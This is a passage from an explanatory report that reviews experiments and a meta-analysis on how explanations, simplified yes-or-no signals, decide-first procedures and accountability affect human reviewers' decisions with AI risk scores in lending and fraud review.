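| Reasons that revealed a penalty for race or sex (*Preference for Explainable AI*) | People acting as loan officers | Approving real past loans | More overrides of profitable recommendations | Almost certainly, since it predicted real defaults |
| Anchors (Alufaisan and colleagues) | 300 crowd workers, of whom 100 saw anchors | Judging income or reoffending | No significant gain over predictions alone | Yes, in about 16% and 31% of cases |
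| Two answers with written explanations (Xu and colleagues) | Online participants | Questions the model found hard | About 10 points more accurate, mostly where the model was right | Yes, on about 62% of questions |
| Written case with evidence for and against (Torres and colleagues) | None | Artificial money-laundering alerts | Unknown | Yes |

### What happens when the experiments are pooled?

Haag's meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles, all on decisions that were either right or wrong. He compared people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had only the prediction. In these comparisons, which involved about 7,700 participants, explanations raised performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, where participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points,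 that would be roughly one more correct decision in 100.

People given both a prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people given no help. Most of that benefit evidently came from the prediction.

An average effect of 0.09 is too small for most experiments to detect. A researcher would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and Alufaisan and colleagues had 50. When one experiment reports a significant benefit and another reports none, both may have measured the same small effect and got different results by chance.

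Even that small average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that weaknesses in its design or reporting distorted the result. The most common problem was too little information about how researchers had assigned people to groups. The average gain was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the four at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and could be zero (p = 0.06). The low-risk group is also less strict than its name suggests, because Haag included studies whose only weakness was the lack of a plan registered in advance. He found no sign that researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished.

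He then compared types of explanation, again measuring the gain over a prediction alone in standard deviations.

| Type of explanation | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution and related methods | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attributions had a significant effect, but they aren't necessarily the best type, because the differences between the three could easily be chance (p = 0.49). The intervals for the other two are wide enough to include both a larger benefit than attributions have shown and real harm. Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance, but the data support only the weaker conclusion that no such effect has been shown.

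The categories are also broad. Haag counted anchors as counterfactuals, although an anchor lists facts that keep a prediction the same and a counterfactual lists changes that would reverse it. He didn't separate explanations that people could check from those they couldn't. If the verification account is right, checkable and uncheckable explanations of the same type should differ more in their effect on decisions than the types do, and averaging them would hide that difference.

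Accuracy can also rise without reviewers catching more of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and people follow 70% of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. They make 64 correct decisions in 100. If an explanation persuades them to follow 75%, still without distinguishing right from wrong, they make 67.5 correct decisions but also accept more bad advice. That 3.5-point gain is several times the average gain Haag found, yet the reviewers are no better at oversight.

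Lu and Zhang found that an explanation helped only in combination with extensive information, so an average over many experiments could be close to zero even if the combination works. Participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment did not have extensive information, since the two datasets contained only 7 and 14 facts about each person. Haag also found that much of the variation came from a few unusual results. After he removed five of these, the remaining results were fairly consistent, although the average barely changed. A few settings may therefore differ sharply from the rest, and a lender with detailed files and experienced evaluators could be one of them.

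Lu and Zhang's result may also be a lucky exception. Among dozens of tests of explanations, some will look better than they should, and readers tend to remember those. To settle the matter, a second lender would have to repeat the experiment, preferably with one explanation that evaluators can check against the file and one they can't.

The pooled figures are weak evidence about professional fraud analysts. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several versions of the screen, which rules out both merchant experiments. His measure also weights all errors equally, though some cost the merchant more than others.

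Studies of working reviewers have mostly tested feature attributions and similar lists of the model's main signals. Nobody appears to have tested how counterfactual explanations, similar past cases or written arguments with cited evidence affect working reviewers' decisions on real risk flags. These formats could most easily point a reviewer to a payslip, an earlier outcome or a missing document.

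## Does changing the flag or the procedure work better than explaining it?

An employer can change how reviewers use a flag without revealing the model's reasons. It can simplify the score, withhold it until the reviewer has reached a decision, or change who is accountable for the result. Of these changes, replacing a percentage with a yes or no has the strongest evidence. In an experiment, it raised accuracy by more than explanations usually do, but the participants had no information that the AI lacked.

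### A yes or no instead of a percentage

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, gave 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors 60 past loan applications each from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. The participants had worked in lending for an average of 12 years. Each application listed the loan size and repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct decision, which meant approving someone who had repaid on time or denying someone who hadn't.

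After ten practice cases, each participant decided ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay. In the other three they learned only whether that estimate was above or below a threshold, which Dreyfuss and Hoong set at 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What participants saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
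|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's percentage | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% signal beat the percentage by 4 points and no AI by 6. After Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications, its advantage over the percentage was 2.9 points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6. Participants also decided about 7% faster with the signal than with the percentage. The percentage was not significantly better than no AI.

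People can decide better with less information, such as a yes or no instead of a percentage. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and she always moves halfway from her own estimate to the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 56%, she ends up at 48% and refuses, although the AI is the better judge and favours approval. If she learns only that the estimate is above 50%, she has to use the average of all such estimates, say 70%. She then ends up at 55% and approves. The yes or no gives a weak recommendation more influence because she treats it as one of average strength.

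It also weakens the strong ones. The table applies the same halfway rule to four applicants, assuming that figures below 50% average 30%.

| Officer's own estimate | AI's figure | With the percentage | With the yes or no | What the AI alone would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 48%, refuses | 55%, approves | Approve |
| 60% | 44% | 52%, approves | 45%, refuses | Refuse |
| 20% | 90% | 55%, approves | 45%, refuses | Approve |
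| 80% | 10% | 45%, refuses | 55%, approves | Refuse |

The simpler signal corrects the officer on the first two applicants and misleads her on the last two. It helps overall if small disagreements are more common than large ones, which is likely when she and the AI read mostly the same file. The participants did give the AI too little weight. They tended to follow the 50% signal when their own estimate was between 40% and 90%, and to disregard it otherwise.

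"Yes" may also sound more like an instruction than "56%" does. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that participants considered what the signal meant, because they approved more of the applicants above 70% than of those above 30%. But applicants above 70% also have better files, so participants might have approved more of them even if they ignored the cutoff.

However it works, the signal can only have helped by getting people to follow the AI more. The AI had every fact on the application and more, and participants' own estimates added nothing to its predictions. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than participants with the best signal. The experiment therefore shows how to get people to follow a model that is more accurate than they are, but not how to help them catch its mistakes. If the model got worse, a signal that made people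 follow it more readily would lead them to accept more of its errors.

The result may not carry over to other tasks either. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which online participants who checked facts gained nothing from coarser signals. The two experiments used different tasks and different people, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

When participants were offered a choice at the end, 69 of the 149 wanted the percentage, 45 wanted a yes or no, and 35 wanted no AI. Asked where they would set the cutoff, many chose a figure above 50%, though the 70% cutoff had produced the worst results. They may have chosen higher figures because lenders often train staff to look for clearly good applicants.

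### Where should the line go?

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best threshold for the flag is close to the point at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. The proof assumes that a small change in the threshold would hardly change who follows the flag, and that the people who follow it are much like everyone else.

That point was 50% in the experiment because both kinds of mistake cost participants the same 10 cents. In real lending they seldom do. If a default loses the lender *L* and a repaid loan earns it *G*, approval is worthwhile when the chance of repayment is greater than

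*L* / (*L* + *G*).

If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, the line for approving a loan should be an 80% chance of repayment. For the online merchant described earlier, the line for declining an order should be a 21% chance of fraud. If the merchant set it at 50% instead, an analyst might approve a $100 order with a 40% fraud risk because it was "below the line." The merchant would expect to lose $120 by approving that order and $48 by declining it.

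A badly placed cutoff can cancel the benefit. For example, "below 70%" groups applicants with a 65% chance of repaying, whom participants should have approved, with applicants who have a 20% chance. The cutoff also has to correspond to a real probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong converted the model's raw scores into chances of repayment before setting the cutoff, and a bank that skipped this step might not know what chance of repayment its "yes" indicated.

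People also differ in how they respond. Men gained 9.5 points from the 50% signal compared with no AI, while women gained 2.6. Less experienced participants gained more than more experienced ones. Dreyfuss and Hoong used a statistical model of each person's past decisions to predict that 45% of participants would do better with the line at 30% or 70%, and that setting the line for each person would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. They have registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, to adapt the signal to individual underwriters.

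### What a simpler signal costs an informed reviewer

A yes or no from the model can lead a reviewer to a worse decision when she knows something the model doesn't, because it doesn't show how strongly the model disagrees with her. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant's employer is about to close, that such news is three times as common among people who default as among people who repay, and that nothing in the model's data reflects it. If the model gave the applicant a 56% chance of repaying, the news lowers it to 30%, and she should refuse the loan. If the model gave 95%, the news lowers it only to 86%, and she should approve it.

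If her screen shows only "above 50%", she can't tell these applicants apart. She works from the average of 70%, arrives at 44% and refuses both. Her reasoning is sound, but she has turned away a good customer. A second threshold at 75% would let her decide both cases correctly. Some American mortgage lenders already receive three categories instead of two. The underwriting software of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, sorts applications into groups such as "approve", "refer" and "ineligible".

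*Second Opinions* offers evidence that reviewers can have private knowledge, using data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly picks some borrowers for verification by a person. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, reviewers raised interest rates for some, and their changes predicted default better than the AI's prediction could alone. Higher rates can themselves push borrowers into default, but the analysis attributes the result to better screening. These reviewers were also setting a price, so a yes or no would be too crude even if they had no private knowledge.

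People who have extra information may still combine it badly with a score. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same facts. A loan officer could make the same mistake with the lawsuit in the earlier example.

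Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these errors, it is usually better to give each case either to the AI or to a person than to have a person decide with the AI's help. The merchant already does this with very high and very low scores. But a score shows where the model is uncertain, which isn't necessarily where people know more. In the slider experiment, discretion helped with private firms that had little public information, so a lender might benefit from sending those customers to its officers, whatever their scores. Sorting cases this way is possible only where the law and the employer's rules allow software to decide alone.

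### Deciding before seeing the score

When reviewers must record a decision before seeing the score, they can't copy the score or be swayed by it in that first decision. This should suit reviewers who have information the model lacks, since they have to work out their own view before seeing a score that might lead them to stop thinking about the case.

Evaluators worked this way in the loan experiment that Tian Lu discussed in the earlier interview. He ran it with Hongchang Wang and Yingjie Zhang, and they report it in *The Power of Disagreement*. Each evaluator decided on an application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation, then made a final decision. The final decisions, both approvals and refusals, were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, whereas Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants never came close to beating their AI.

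But the evaluators decided before seeing the algorithm's recommendation in all four versions of the experiment. The versions differed only in how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. No group saw the recommendation from the start, so nobody can tell how much deciding first contributed.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested changes to the procedure more directly, though almost in passing. In most cases, participants estimated the applicant's chance of repaying from the application alone before seeing the AI's signal. In a random 10% of cases, they gave only a final estimate. In another random 10%, which overlapped with the first, they saw the AI's signal before the application. Neither change systematically affected their decisions or final estimates.

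This result counts against the idea that an early score does much damage by itself, but the test was mild. Participants stated a probability without committing to a decision. They also knew that the next screen would probably ask for an early estimate, so they may have got into the habit of forming one. And because they tended to trust the AI too little, the procedure had little excessive deference to correct. It might help more where reviewers accept nearly everything.

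Deciding before seeing the score also takes more time. Seeing the score saved the merchant's analysts about 6 seconds per order, excluding escalations. Giving up that saving would add nearly 17 hours of work over 10,000 orders, not counting time spent reconsidering decisions. Even with the score hidden, an investigator who opens an alert knows that the software flagged the case, unless the employer mixes in some unflagged cases.

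In return, the employer gets the unaided decisions it needs to measure how well reviewers rely on the score. It could collect these from a random sample of cases and skip the extra step in the rest.

### Telling reviewers to disagree

When an Arizona State University interviewer asked Lu how he had encouraged disagreement, he replied that he had varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main signals. No group received encouragement that another group lacked. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim, in the university's introduction to the interview, that loan officers did better "when they were encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations.

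His results give little support for encouraging evaluators to disagree with the algorithm in general. Evaluators gained from disagreeing when the algorithm's signals contradicted each other, but not from disagreeing more overall. They also disagreed more when they and the algorithm judged applications differently, but those differences did not improve the outcome.

Overriding a model more often can increase total errors, even when the reviewer corrects more of the model's mistakes. The reviewer in the earlier example overrode 6 of the model's 10 wrong recommendations and 8 of its 90 right ones, which left 12 errors in 100 cases. If a manager's encouragement increases both kinds of override by a quarter, she corrects 7.5 of the model's errors and adds 10 of her own, leaving 12.5.

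Now suppose contradictory signals turn up in half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones. In 100 cases, that makes 5 wrong and 9 right, so the model is wrong in 36% of the contradictory cases, compared with 10% of all cases. If wrongly overriding the model is as bad as wrongly accepting its recommendation, she can justify an override in these cases with evidence only 1.8 times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. Across all cases, she would need a ratio of 9. A prompt that appeared only in those 14 cases would focus her effort where it was most likely to help.

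Lu's evaluators spotted the contradictions themselves in the reasons on their screens. In principle, software could detect the contradictions and mark the case "check again" without showing any reasons. That might appeal to the Dutch bank that hides its mortgage model from its middle office for fear of gaming. But evaluators who can't see the contradiction wouldn't know what to check, so the prompt might work less well than showing the reasons did.

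Lu and his colleagues have tested other kinds of prompts with microloan evaluators. His research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, summarises two field experiments that are still under peer review. In one, evaluators received guidance to imagine the borrower's position and consider their circumstances while weighing the AI's recommendation. They deliberated more and made more accurate decisions. In the other, a nudge presented the evaluator, not the AI, as the main authority. Evaluators then processed more of the information, used the AI's advice more selectively and felt more responsible for the result.

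The only reported finding about decision quality in the second experiment is that it got no worse. Evaluators can look and feel more engaged without making better decisions, much as the merchant's analysts grew more confident with explanations that didn't help them. The first prompt is more promising, perhaps because it gave evaluators something specific to think about. It might be less suitable for fraud review, where a fraudster sometimes hopes for a sympathetic reading of the customer's circumstances.

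### A score that someone else will see

Reviewers may also take more care if they know that somebody will compare their decision with the model's. Paravisini (2013) describes a randomised trial at a bank that was introducing credit scores for loan applications. The scores led the bank's credit committees to put more effort into applications that were difficult to evaluate, and increased their output on those applications.

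In a second version, the committees had to evaluate the application before they saw the score, but knew that every member would see it immediately afterwards. Their output rose almost as much, although they had no new information during the evaluation. Expecting the score seems to have worked as a check on the people in the room, because a loan officer who has been too cautious, or too friendly with a borrower, will find it harder to mislead the committee when the score may soon contradict him.

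This is also a decide-first procedure, and it suggests that such procedures can work by making reviewers accountable as well as by protecting them from anchoring. If so, a reviewer who works alone and whose first answer nobody reads would get only part of the benefit. However, a committee that decides more of the difficult applications has not necessarily judged each one more accurately.

Another experiment summarised on Lu's page varied who saw the AI's recommendations in the purchasing department of a Chinese environmental technology firm. When only managers saw them, their buyers put in more effort because they felt monitored and in competition with the AI. When the buyers received the recommendations themselves, they relied on them too much and put in less effort, and costs rose.

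A compliance department could copy this arrangement by letting a team leader see the scores and return any case in which the investigator's conclusion seems inconsistent with them. But buying supplies is very different from judging suspicious payments, and the manuscript is unfinished. A manager who has only the score may also wrongly overrule a buyer or investigator who has relevant private knowledge, a risk the researchers themselves raise.

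What reviewers are held accountable for also matters. After the lender in Chen and colleagues' study began counting defaults when it assessed reviewers, some kinds of override improved and others got worse.

### Responsibility without the means to use it

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crediting Humans* that people should be liable for an automated process only if they have adequate means of influencing it. Otherwise, a company can add a human reviewer mainly to take the blame. Their study used documents, round-table discussions and interviews with experts to map who does what between a loan application and the decision in German consumer lending.

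The research institute HIIG, where most of the team works, describes how authority is divided at the bank. Software marks applications green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff meet the customer and can see the credit scores, but they have no power to decide green or red cases, and risk analysts make the final decision on yellow ones. So front-desk staff usually can't act on what they learn from a customer unless they persuade an analyst to handle the case by hand, as happened with the parents on leave. A nudge telling front-desk staff that they were the main authority would be false.

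Many staff also lack the knowledge to question the system sensibly. Some of the institute's interviewees did not know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI (most of the systems used fixed rules). The institute warns that such employees may accept recommendations uncritically or doubt them too much, and it recommends regular training. As for time, it mentions a shortage of skilled staff as one of the pressures on decisions. The study identifies conditions that people in the business consider important, but it doesn't measure how decisions change when a bank improves one of them.

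A lender that doesn't give reviewers these means also takes a legal risk. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Züger and colleagues read a European Court of Justice ruling on the German credit agency Schufa to mean that a decision can still count as automated when a person makes it, if that person "draws strongly" on the system's output. If a lender simplified its signal until its officers hardly ever departed from it, its decisions might become more accurate, but on this reading it might no longer be able to claim that people were making them.

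### How do these changes compare with explanations?

Dreyfuss and Hoong's test of the yes-or-no signal can be roughly compared with most experiments on explanations, because it also used the model's bare output as the baseline and counted correct decisions. The signal raised the share of correct decisions by 3 to 4 percentage points. In Haag's pooled analysis, explanations raised it by the equivalent of roughly 1 point on average.

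The comparison overstates the signal's advantage over explanations. Haag's average covers many tasks, including some in which following the model more would have helped little. Dreyfuss and Hoong chose a task in which the AI had all the information the participants had, and the participants trusted it too little, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have looked effective. A persuasive explanation might have worked as well, but Dreyfuss and Hoong didn't test one.

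The difference in speed is clearer. The simpler signal saved participants about 3 seconds per application, while explanations tended to slow the merchant's analysts. The changes in responsibility can't be included in the comparison at all, because the experiments on them mostly measured effort, output or how people felt about their work.

*The Power of Disagreement* comes closest to testing an explanation and another change side by side, since it varied both whether evaluators saw the algorithm's reasons and how much information they had about the applicant. Showing the reasons reduced the benefit of working with the algorithm when evaluators had limited information, and increased it when they had rich information. This agrees with Lu and Zhang's other trial, though the two are not independent.

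A lender whose officers have little information about the borrower may do better to hide the AI's reasons. Those officers also have the least private knowledge, so they would lose little by seeing a yes or no instead of a percentage. Officers with full files and direct contact with the borrower have more use for the reasons, and they need the percentage to judge how much weight to give their own information.
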